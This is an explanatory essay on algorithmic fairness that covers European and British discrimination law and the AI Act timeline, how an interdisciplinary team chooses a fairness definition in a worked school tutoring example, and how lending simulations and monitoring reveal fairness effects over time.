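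As with conditional demographic parity, the adjustment has to be legitimate. If the employer had steered group B toward the office job, adjusting for the job would hide the discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues compare choosing an adjustment to deciding what counts as a justification in law. European law makes the employer prove its justification, but a court that relies on an adjusted statistic accepts the adjustment as legitimate before the employer has proved anything. The court should therefore see the unadjusted figures too, and require the employer to defend each adjustment.

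Adjusting for several characteristics at once also divides people into small groups, in which chance can produce large gaps. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes tests that adapt to a group's size and identify groups too small to support a conclusion. Wachter and colleagues usually prefer to average the results, as in the Berkeley example, but an average can hide that one department favors men and another favors women.

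The measure can also make a disparity look small when the protected group is small. Wachter and colleagues consider an employer that refuses to hire men with beards. Using their figures, 37% of British men have facial hair and 0.8% are Sikh. If all the Sikh men have beards, they make up about 2.2% of the rejected men and none of the accepted ones. The difference is only about two percentage points, yet the rule excludes every Sikh man and only about 36% of other men. Reporting each group's selection rate alongside the shares would show this.

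Wachter and colleagues accept that their measure cannot establish that discrimination is illegal. It provides evidence of particular disadvantage, the second step of the legal test. The court must still decide whom to compare, how large a gap matters and whether the employer has justified it.

### What other metrics assume

Weerts and colleagues agree that no single metric or threshold can establish compliance. In their analysis, equalized odds allows selection rates to differ between groups when the recorded outcome differs, while demographic parity does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell believe that European law aims to reduce existing inequality, so in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* they recommend "bias transforming" metrics, which do not take that inequality as their starting point. Their argument is a good reason for a court to start with selection rates. But an employer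 can defend unequal rates by proving that the outcome it predicts is what the job requires.

Unequal error rates can matter too. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that face recognition software for online exams often failed to recognize her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with research on the accuracy of such software, was enough to shift the burden of proof to her university. Comparing selection rates would help little in such a case, because the software was supposed to recognize every student.

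European law also restricts how an organization may correct a gap between groups. The employer could reach demographic parity by interviewing fewer people from group A, and some algorithms do this. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with cases in which the Court of Justice required employers to extend a benefit to the disadvantaged group instead of withdrawing it from everyone else. An employer can follow that approach by interviewing more people from the disadvantaged group, but it has a limited number of jobs to offer.

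Separate cut-offs for each group are also risky. European law permits some measures that favor a disadvantaged group but does not require them. The Court has accepted flexible quotas and rejected automatic ones, and a cut-off that a computer applies to every applicant without exception looks more like an automatic quota.

### An accurate distinction that the law forbids

Car insurers long charged men and women different prices because their claims differed. A European directive on sex discrimination in goods and services let member states permit such prices if accurate statistics supported them. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exemption because it had no end date and so was incompatible with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Insurers had to stop using sex to set prices in new contracts from December 21, 2012.

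Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and yearly claims average €600 for men and €400 for women. If it knows only each customer's sex, its most accurate prices, before costs and profit, are those averages. After the ruling, it must charge everyone €500. The prediction behind that price is too high for women and too low for men, so it is not calibrated for either sex.

As with Hedden's unlabelled coins, calibration here would require using group membership, and Test-Achats forbids insurers from using sex even when the statistics are correct. Under the ruling, the insurer can still check whether its prices are calibrated and improve them with information such as annual mileage. But if women or men fare worse as a result, the insurer may have to justify using that information under the test for indirect discrimination.

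### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring and education. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the trade association Leaseurope, notes that the category also includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

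The Act does not specify how to measure bias. Grazioso and colleagues note that it leaves the choice of metric to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to the courts that interpret discrimination law. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but the provider, or an employer using its system, can still lose a discrimination case.

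No recognized standard yet specifies a bias metric. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the first standard to support the Act received official recognition on October 14, 2026, but it concerns quality management. The proposed standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month. Whoever writes it could settle questions that Wachter and colleagues wanted to leave to courts and legislators. In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

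The European Union postponed these duties partly because the standards were late. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites that delay as one reason for amending the Act. The duties for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, Leaseurope gives the date as August 2, 2028.

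Discrimination law already applies. According to Napolitano, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator ruled in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. Both rulings followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into who saw the advertisements.

A company may need data that European privacy law normally restricts to test for bias. Restricted data include racial or ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age. The 2026 regulation's new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems, whether high-risk or not, use restricted data to detect and correct bias. The article already applies, so companies can test their systems before the other duties begin.

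Article 4a gives companies only a narrow permission to use sensitive data to correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions for high-risk systems. The data must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymized data must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A company can therefore measure a racial gap, but it can't keep a permanent file on its applicants' ethnicity for this purpose. Article 4a also doesn't supply ethnicity data that a company never asked its applicants for.

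### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept a similar test in its Equality Act 2010 after leaving the European Union. If a practice disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Act does not specify a fairness metric. Wachter and colleagues note that British courts have used statistics more often than courts elsewhere in Europe. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. This helps people who are challenging a model they cannot inspect.

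British public bodies must also consider equality before anyone sues. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The European AI Act does not apply to a system used only in Britain, but a British company that sells a hiring system in the European Union must comply with it.

### One firm on both sides of the Atlantic

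Suppose a firm uses the same model to select applicants in New York and Paris. In both cities it would have to compare selection rates, show that the model measures what the job requires and avoid setting a separate cut-off for each racial group, but its lawyers would need to prepare different evidence in each city.

In New York, an impact ratio above 0.8 offers some reassurance, at least while the federal guidelines remain in effect, and a rejected applicant who argues that a less discriminatory model exists has to identify it. No ratio offers comparable reassurance in Paris, where the firm would have to prove that its method is necessary, so it should record which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. By December 2027, the model's provider would also have to meet the AI Act's duties on data and bias, and the firm would have duties of its own as a user.

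The difference between US and EU law is larger for lenders while the federal credit rule of July 2026, which rejects disparate impact claims, remains in force. A lender that used the same model for car loans in the European Union would have to justify any particular disadvantage it caused people of one race or sex.

The firm would also need separate procedures for data. In New York, it would need applicants' race and sex for the audit the city requires. In Paris, it could use racial data only if it met the strict conditions of Article 4a, and it would have to delete the data after correcting the bias. The firm might therefore be unable to repeat its published New York audit in France.

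## How does an interdisciplinary team choose a definition?

Since neither American nor European law prescribes a definition of fairness, each organization has to choose one. The choice depends on what the label measures, how much harm each kind of mistake does, what the law allows and what the data can support. Few people know about all of these, which is the main argument for giving the decision to an interdisciplinary team with technical, legal, social-science and domain expertise. The team should also hear from the people the system makes or informs decisions about.

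### Deciding what to predict

Before a team can compare definitions, it has to decide what the model is for. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three choices at this stage: the outcome to predict, the information to predict it from, and the population to make predictions about.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how one company made the first of these choices. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

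The business staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance, so the team first planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers shared records of whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores instead, but had them for only about 10% of people, and only as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next. Market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above 500, so the team simplified the task to predicting who had a score above 500. Its best models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

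Each step solved a practical problem but also changed who stood to benefit. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer, though it would have repeated the dealers' past preferences. The 500 cutoff would have excluded everyone below it, including people like those dealers had financed before, but it might have led dealers to consider others they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't decide which version is fairer, but they found that nobody on the project explicitly debated the question. This was one project, and it never reached a customer, but they saw similar dynamics in the firm's other projects. An auditor who arrived at the end and compared error rates for "score above 500" would have accepted the choice of that target, the most important decision, without examining it.

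Sometimes a model's purpose is itself unfair. Some American universities use models to set financial aid. Passi and Barocas cite a calculation that such a university can collect an extra $240,000 in tuition over four years by splitting a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Even if the model predicted applicants' responses to discounts equally well for every group, using it this way would still move aid from poor students to richer ones.

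### Checking the label

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as social class or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to the labels that models learn from. It begins with reliability, which means that repeated measurements of an unchanged thing should agree. Its example is Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a model rated by changes in his pupils' test scores. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else as well.

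A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also set out seven tests of validity. For the school, the tests would raise these questions.

| Test | Question for the school |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the pupils with failing grades seem, to people who know them, to be struggling? |
| Content validity | Does a failing grade cover everything the school means by needing tutoring, and nothing else? |
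| Convergent validity | Do grades agree with another sound measure of the same need? |
| Discriminant validity | Do grades also reflect something unrelated to need, such as behavior in class? |
| Predictive validity | Do pupils with failing grades go on to do worse in later courses? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do grades fit what researchers already know, for instance that long absences harm learning? |
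| Consequential validity | What will happen if the school acts on grades? Will teachers start to mark differently? |

Instead, data scientists usually check whether a model predicts the label accurately for new people. The hospital model that predicted patients' costs passed that check, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that it had problems with discriminant and predictive validity, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill.

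A test of convergent validity has to compare scores with a measure from a different source. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, but only because the tools share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the team has to decide whether a label is good enough to use. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, researchers still had to develop protocols for these checks. The approach has since spread beyond risk scores, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

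### Knowledge that is not in the data

Domain experts know what harm each kind of mistake does and how the records were made. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, describes a hypothetical hospital that scores patients from 0 to 20 for their risk of an emergency return after discharge. Poorer patients often have short medical records because they find it harder to get care. If the model treats a short record as a sign of good health, the hospital will send some of them home too soon. A doctor who has worked with such patients could warn the team, but a data scientist who sees only the records might not notice the problem. Domain experts also have blind spots. The school's teachers know more than anyone about its failing grades, but they gave those grades, so they shouldn't be the only people to check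 them.

Affected people may know of harms that neither the data nor the professionals reveal. In another imagined case in the workbook, a model invites people to cervical screening if their medical record says "female" and gives an age between 25 and 64. Transgender men whose records say "male" would get no invitation, even if they need screening. Comparing invitation rates across ethnic groups would not expose the problem, and the database has no category that would. A transgender patient could have explained the problem before anyone wrote code.

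Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, calculated claimants' earnings by adding up the wages they received in a fixed one-month period, according to Human Rights Watch findings reported by Jacobs and Wallach. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Claimants with irregular paydays could have spotted this problem.

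Lawyers know which comparisons a court will make and which remedies the law permits. Without a lawyer, a team might give each racial group its own cut-off and learn only later that this was illegal, or it might be too cautious to compare several models before choosing one. Statisticians know which definitions conflict and when a group is too small to support a conclusion. If only 20 pupils in a group would fail, each one the school misses adds five percentage points to the false negative rate.

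### One word, several meanings

These people use the same words for different things, which creates a new difficulty when they work together. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) reviews how several disciplines write about fairness. Lawyers often mean a fair procedure, in which people can see the evidence against them and challenge it, or a ban on using certain characteristics. Philosophers connect fairness to virtue, duty, consequences or what people would agree to. Social scientists look at institutions and power, and some object to treating race as a variable in a dataset, because society creates racial categories and gives them their meaning. Mathematicians and computer scientists look for a property of an allocation or a statistic that they can calculate.

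Even the word "algorithm" causes confusion. Computer scientists generally use it to mean a precise series of computational steps, whereas the communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses it to mean the overall process, including the decisions people make. A programmer who calls an algorithm fair and a sociologist who calls it unfair may therefore be judging different things.

Mulligan and colleagues use COMPAS to show how much a narrow debate can leave out. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which statistic to equalize, but both examined the scores in isolation. That left out the aims of legislators, who had promoted risk scores to limit judges' biases, and the concerns of defendants, who wanted justice in their own cases, including the chance to correct mistakes. The people who used such tools did not always trust them either. The sociologist Angèle Christin found that some probation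 officers changed the information they entered until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. Where that happens, a test of the tool's original scores is a poor guide to how defendants are treated.

To help teams find such differences early, Mulligan and colleagues wrote a list of questions called a fairness analytic. What is fairness for in this case? From whose point of view? How much of the surrounding organization counts as part of the system? Who could violate fairness, and what harm would follow? The list deliberately doesn't lead to a definition. They based it on their reading and their experience of confused meetings, and had not yet used it on a live project when they published it.

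The analytic can resolve disagreements that are only verbal, but some would remain even if everyone used words the same way. Jacobs and Wallach argue that equal error rates and equal predictive values measure two different ideas of fairness, so choosing between them means choosing between values. They add that presenting this choice as a mathematical problem hides it from the people it will affect most.

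### Five abstraction traps

Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. This makes code easy to reuse, but *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that it also hides much of what makes a system fair or unfair. The paper describes five resulting mistakes, called traps, and suggests that designers check for them in the order below.

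| Trap | The mistake | A question for the school |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | Would smaller classes help more than a model? |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new system changes people's behavior and values | Will teachers stop speaking up for children the model did not select? |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | Can parents find out why a child was refused, and object? |
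| Portability | Reusing a system designed for another setting | Did the developer train the model at a school with different pupils or marking? |
| Framing | Testing the model without the people and institutions around it | Do the selected children actually get tutored? |

The check for solutionism comes first because the other checks are unnecessary if the organization shouldn't build the model at all. For bail, Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare a risk score with policies that would remove the need for it, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes. Mulligan and colleagues mention a simpler measure, sending defendants reminders of their court dates.

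Of these traps, fairness metrics are most likely to conceal the framing trap. A developer might promise that racial disparities will stay below some limit if judges use the recommended cut-offs. The promise may not hold if judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, and it may be worthless if they depart from them more often for one group. The ripple effect is harder to measure. Punishment has several aims, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score that predicts new crimes may lead judges to focus on keeping dangerous people locked up.

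Selbst and colleagues accept that no team could model everything that surrounds a system, so they recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge's response, and stating what the analysis leaves out. They also warn that designers can listen only to groups that already have a public voice or know the researchers. A school that invites only the parents who already come to every meeting would make this mistake.

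### Flowcharts, workbooks and questionnaires

Several published procedures try to break the choice of a definition into steps. The shortest is the "fairness tree" that comes with Aequitas, an auditing toolkit first developed at the University of Chicago. Users begin by deciding whether they are concerned about who gets selected or who suffers from mistakes. If they choose mistakes, they state whether selection punishes people or helps them, and then whom they most want to protect. For example, a school that selects children for help and wants to protect those in need arrives at equal false negative rates.

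A welfare office that investigates fraud would take the punitive branch of the tree. It would then have to choose whether to protect all innocent claimants, which calls for equal false positive rates, or the people it investigates, which calls for equal shares of wrongly accused people among them. With the numbers from the tutoring table, the false positive rates would be equal but the shares of wrongly accused people would not. The tree identifies this choice but doesn't give the office a reason to prefer either option.

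*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed flowchart with twelve criteria. Users first say whether they are assessing the data or the model's results, what kind of model they have, and whether they suspect bias in the data. They then consider whether they can measure how similar two people are, and whether a rule or policy calls for similar selection rates. Later questions cover the form of the output, whether the cut-off is fixed, whether base rates are equal, and which mistakes matter most.

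Even with the additional questions, the school could follow the guide conscientiously and report either a pass or a failure. For decisions in which false negatives matter most, Barr and colleagues recommend equal opportunity or equal negative predictive values. The tutoring system satisfies the first but violates the second. When base rates differ for no apparent reason, they recommend assessing scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. One such measure is balance for the positive class, which the tutoring scores violate because struggling children in group B score lower on average.

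Some of the advice is also mistaken. Barr and colleagues write that, in one example with unequal base rates, equal error rates are impossible at any level of accuracy. The tutoring table is a counterexample, as it was when Petersen and Novick made the same mistake. Barr and colleagues prefer group-fairness definitions to individual fairness when the data may be biased, because group definitions compare predictions with actual outcomes. But if the recorded outcomes are biased, so is the comparison, as the experiment on age discrimination in hiring showed. They also describe the four-fifths rule as a requirement that two groups' chances of acceptance differ by no more than 20%, but it is a rule of thumb about the ratio of those chances. These researchers work in engineering, law and psychology, so a mix of disciplines does not by itself prevent such errors.

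The Alan Turing Institute workbook by Leslie and colleagues covers more of a project but is less prescriptive about the metric. Participants examine the data, the purpose and the design of the model before they turn to fairness metrics, and afterwards they consider how staff will use the results. The workbook describes six definitions, four for groups and two for individuals, but has no flowchart for choosing among them. A team must make sure its choice is lawful, consult experts where appropriate, and think through the practical consequences of each definition for its project.

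The next step in the workbook is a fairness position statement, in which the team explains in plain language which definition it has chosen and why. The statement lets other people examine the value judgment, though it doesn't make that judgment any easier. An organization that picks a metric because its system passes it will find it hard to justify that choice convincingly, particularly if it has to publish the statement before the results are in.

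Small organizations may not have all the necessary experts. Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues (2025), in *AI-fairness*, first tried to get specialists from different fields to agree on a shared method, but found the literature too large and the process too slow. They now propose FAIRBRIDGE, a system in which experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science write a bank of questions and permitted answers. The questions run from general to specific, and each answer determines what comes next. An early question is whether the organization already has data, a model, both or neither. The managers responsible for the AI system answer the questions, while technical staff supply the facts and experts can suggest answers.

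This would let a small school use expert knowledge without hiring every expert. The weakness is that the people who answer the questionnaire also have the most to gain from the system. Affected people appear in it mainly as a group for managers to identify, and Ciatto and colleagues rely on social, legal and ethical experts to represent their interests.

### The school's decision

A team can borrow from all of these procedures, but it will still need to use judgment. Suppose the school is a US public school and groups A and B are racial groups. The school appoints a team consisting of a deputy principal, a teacher, a tutor, an education researcher, a statistician, a lawyer, two parents and a former pupil.

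At the first meeting, the deputy principal proposes that the program aim to raise the school's pass rate. The researcher objects that this would favor children just below the pass mark, who need the least help to cross it. The team agrees instead that the program should reach the children who would otherwise fail the year. It considers offering tutoring to anyone who asks, without using a model, but the tutor expects the most confident families to ask first.

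One of the parents then points out that tutoring is after school, when the last bus to a neighborhood with many group B families has already left. If a quarter of the selected children in group B could not stay, the tutoring table would still show that the school had selected 80% of those who would fail, but only 60% of them would get help. The school moves tutoring to the middle of the day so that these children can attend, which no choice of metric would have made possible.

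The team next checks the label. The researcher arranges for teachers from another school to re-mark last year's exam papers without seeing any names. They begin with the papers of 200 pupils in each group who had passed. In group A every pass stands, but in group B 20 of the 200 should have failed. The school then has them re-mark the rest and finds that 80 of group B's 800 passes should have been fails. All the other grades are correct.

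This changes the assessment of the original model, which had identical error rates in the two groups when measured against the recorded grades. In group B, 280 children needed help, not 200. The model had selected 160 of the original 200 and, by chance, 16 of the other 80, so it reached 63% of the children in need, compared with 80% in group A.

The lawyer rules out the most direct remedy, a lower cut-off for group B. The school receives federal money, so Title VI forbids it to treat pupils differently because of race, and every pupil must face the same cut-off. The school can still improve the information it uses, so the statistician builds two new models with the corrected label. The first uses grades and attendance, and the second adds a short diagnostic test that every pupil takes. Each model selects enough pupils to fill the 820 places the school can afford.

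| | First model, group A | First model, group B | Second model, group A | Second model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who would fail | 500 | 280 | 500 | 280 |
| Places offered | 560 | 260 | 500 | 320 |
| Places for children who would fail | 420 | 182 | 390 | 212 |
| Share of children in need reached | 84% | 65% | 78% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 70% | 78% | 66% |

Both models reach 602 of the 780 children who would fail, so the team can't choose between them on accuracy. It is considering two definitions of fairness, and each would lead it to a different model. The second model is better on equal opportunity, with a gap of 2 points in the share of children reached, compared with 19 for the first. The first is better on equal positive predictive value, with a gap of 5 points compared with 12.

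The team had already set aside demographic parity, because it trusts the corrected label and the groups' needs still differ. It had also set aside full equalized odds, because giving a place to a child who doesn't need one does little harm. In the remaining choice, the statistician can show that the second model reaches 30 more children in group B and 30 fewer in group A, but she can't say which is fairer.

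The tutor argues that a child who gets a place without needing it loses some free time, while a child the school misses may have to repeat a year. She thinks it matters most that children in need run the same risk of being missed. The teacher disagrees. Under the second model, a third of the places in group B would go to children who would have passed anyway, and he thinks it is wrong to tell so many of these families that their child is likely to fail. One parent sides with him and the others with the tutor. The deputy principal signs the following record because she has the authority to change or stop the program.

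| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To reach children who would otherwise fail the year |
| Label | Failing exams marked without names, because ordinary grades hid need in group B |
| Legal limits | One cut-off for all pupils, and a final choice of model before any family hears a result |
| Definitions considered | Equal opportunity and equal positive predictive value |
| Choice | Equal opportunity, using the second model, because missing a child does more harm than offering an unneeded place |
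| Tolerance | A gap of 5 percentage points in the share of children in need who get a place |
| Dissent | Two members prefer the first model, because the second makes more unneeded offers in group B and reaches 30 fewer children in group A |
| Legal risk | An opponent may call the choice racially motivated; the second model reaches as many children as the first |
| Review | In December, then every July, and sooner if the marking, the pupils or the tutoring changes |

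The entry on legal risk reflects the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about race-neutral actions meant to alter racial balance. That opinion concerned employment. The lawyer thinks the school's choice is defensible but can't promise that a court would agree.

The team chose the 5-point tolerance because 5 points amount to 14 children in group B, and the school can pay for about 15 extra places for children whom teachers refer later. The statistician warns that, with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points in about one year in nine, even if the model were equally good at finding children in both groups. The team therefore agrees to treat a larger gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the model is unfair.

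## Why must the choice be reviewed after deployment?

The school chose equal opportunity because of facts about one year's pupils, marking and tutoring, and any of these can change. Using the model also changes some of them, because it affects who gets help and what the school later learns about each child.

### How a good choice goes out of date

Base rates can change after deployment. Suppose new housing brings more struggling families into group B, and its base rate rises from 28% to 50%, the same as group A's. If the second model's error rates stay the same, it selects about 450 children in group B instead of 320. The school can't afford that many places, so it has to raise the cut-off or find more money. The positive predictive value in group B also rises from 66% to 83%, which makes two team members' earlier objection to the number of unneeded offers in that group much weaker.

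Tutoring can also make the label unreliable, because it hides which children would have failed without it. If tutoring always worked, the only children to fail would be those the school had missed, and a naive check would show a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. Results from a year without tutoring avoid this problem but go out of date. The school could instead assign some places by lottery among children near the cut-off and compare those who got a place with those who didn't. This gives better evidence but denies some children help by chance. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes that random decisions raise ethical concerns in some settings, such as deciding bail by coin flip.

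Lenders have a similar problem, since they see repayments only from people they approved. In policing, the data can reinforce the original decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Ensign and colleagues on how this happens. Police watch high-crime neighborhoods more closely and record more crime there as a result, which gives them a reason to watch those neighborhoods even more closely.

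Staff can change the results even when the model stays the same, for instance if teachers begin to talk more families in group B out of accepting a place.

A school might also start using the scores for something else, such as deciding who repeats a year. Being selected would then be a burden, and equal opportunity would not measure how often children are wrongly held back. Norms and laws change as well. Race-norming was official practice in 1981 and illegal ten years later, and the federal credit rule of July 2026 changed lenders' duties again.

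### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

The best-known demonstration that a fairness rule can backfire over time is the one-step lending model that Liu and colleagues published in 2018. A borrower who repays gains credit score, and one who defaults loses more. If ρ is the probability that someone repays, the expected change in that person's score after a loan is

Δ = 75 × ρ − 150 × (1 − ρ)

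which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. A person who gets no loan keeps the same score. To find the change in a group's average score, one adds up Δ for everyone who gets a loan and divides by the size of the group. The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only from borrowers whose ρ is above 80%.

Suppose a bank has 800 applicants from a majority group, 70% of whom have high credit scores, and 200 from a minority group, 20% of whom do. Applicants with high scores repay 95% of the time and those with low scores 50%. If the bank only maximizes profit, it lends to everyone with a high score and nobody else. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. It can cut the majority's lending rate to 20%, which turns away 400 applicants with high scores, or raise the minority's to 70%, which adds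 100 applicants with low scores. The bank chooses the second option because it is more profitable.

| Minority group | Profit only | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people with high scores | 40 | 40 |
| Loans to people with low scores | 0 | 100 |
| Loans repaid | 38 | 88 |
| Defaults | 2 | 52 |
| Change in the group's average score | +12.75 | −6 |

The harm begins when the minority's lending rate passes the point at which losses from defaults cancel the gains from repayments. Liu and colleagues call this rate β₀, and here it is 54%. They prove that demographic parity will push the minority's lending rate past β₀ if, without that constraint, the bank's lending rate would be above β₀ for the majority and below β₀ for the minority, and if the minority is a small enough share of applicants, which in the example means less than a third. If the minority were larger, the bank would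 lose more on the bad loans than it earned from the majority's good ones, so it would cut the majority's lending rate instead.

For the same reason, a bank that loses more on each default does less harm. If a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank would lend to 20% of each group, and the minority's average score would rise by 12.75 points, as before.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when the loss was four times the profit, but not when it was ten times the profit. Equal opportunity didn't lower the average in either case, but it isn't always safe. In the example above, it would require about 117 loans to low-scoring people in the minority, more than demographic parity requires. They also show that each rule can do harm where the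 other helps, so the two can't be ranked in general.

That study used real scores and repayment rates, but it assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The model also treats a refusal as harmless and measures welfare only by the average score, although 50 of the 100 extra borrowers in the example repaid and gained. Demographic parity is less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how many people in the minority would repay, because the bank was then lending to too few of them.

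Two years later, D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending problem to many rounds in simulations that Srinivasan (2020) summarizes in *ML-fairness-gym*. A lender that followed equal opportunity widened the gap in credit scores more than one that maximized profit, but it also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Whether the group was better off depends on whether one looks at the credit score gap or the number of loans.

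They also found that a system can pass a fairness check every year and still fail it over the whole period. Suppose a lender approves 50% of creditworthy applicants in both groups one year and 80% in both the next. If one group has 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, and the other has 300 and then 100, the lender approves 72.5% of the first group's creditworthy applicants over the two years and 57.5% of the second's.

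### What later simulations found

Work since these two studies gives more reason for optimism about fairness in general, but not about any one definition. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions have taken effect. In a single round, this can cost a lender almost all its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the cost can be low if the lender invests in people whose scores it expects to rise. With the figures above, these are people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who gain from a loan on average even though the lender loses money at first. Such investment would not help the people with low scores in the example, who have a 50% chance of repaying and can expect a loan to leave them worse off.

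Valdrighi and colleagues identify conditions under which a fairer lending policy also benefits the lender. If the lender aims to improve the position of the worst-off group without lending less to anyone else, this can happen when a loan to a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a refusal would. If it aims to equalize the groups, its gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the other. A trade-off that a team accepted at launch may therefore disappear once people have responded to the policy. But a lender can also appear to do better because its applicants are doing worse. If it counts wrongful refusals as a cost, that cost falls when fewer of the people it refuses would have repaid.

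*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth drawn from census data, and lets them decide whether to apply again. A lender trained to satisfy equal opportunity met its target early and then behaved much like one that only maximized profit. The men started richer and applied four times as often. In one version, the share of women who received a loan in each period fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%, while the share of men rose. Equal opportunity compares only people who apply, so the metric showed no problem. A lender trained to close the wealth gap between men and women nearly closed it and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

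The simulation gives lenders good reason to monitor who applies, but it is a weaker argument for regulating wealth gaps directly. It assumes that richer groups apply more and that defaulting leaves a borrower no poorer. The second assumption removes the harm at the center of Liu and colleagues' model. Such simulations are "what-if" exercises, as *FairSense* (2025) describes its own analyses of lending, opioid risk scores and policing. They mainly help a team decide what to measure, which for a lender includes what happens to borrowers who default.

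The timing of a review also matters. In simulations of policies designed for long-term fairness, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) found large differences between groups in the first 20 steps, before the gaps closed. An early review might stop such a policy before it had worked. It is also a mistake to stop checking after one good result, because *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that chance alone can make two equally placed groups unequal again after they have reached parity.

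### What monitoring can detect

A school can calculate selection rates immediately and see any sudden fall in places for one group. Error rates take longer because the school has to wait for outcomes, and even then it has to separate real changes from chance.

Suppose the school's best estimate after a year is that it reached 390 of the 500 children in need in group A (78%) and 202 of the 280 in group B (72%). The gap is 5.9 points, just over the team's tolerance of 5. A 95% confidence interval for a gap between two shares, p₁ and p₂, among n₁ and n₂ people is approximately

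(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the school, the interval is 5.9 ± 6.4 points, or about −0.5 to 12. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice the tolerance. If a state ran the same program for 5,000 children in need in each group and reached 78% and 72%, the interval would be 4.3 to 7.7 points. That gap is almost certainly real, and the program would have missed 300 more children in one group than in the other. An auditor who flagged only gaps of 10 points or more would still pass the program.

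The same auditor would flag very small groups on weak evidence. Suppose 20 of the children in need have just arrived in the country, and the school reached 13 of them, or 65%, compared with 76% of the others. The gap is 11 points, but two more places for the new arrivals would have cut it to about one point.

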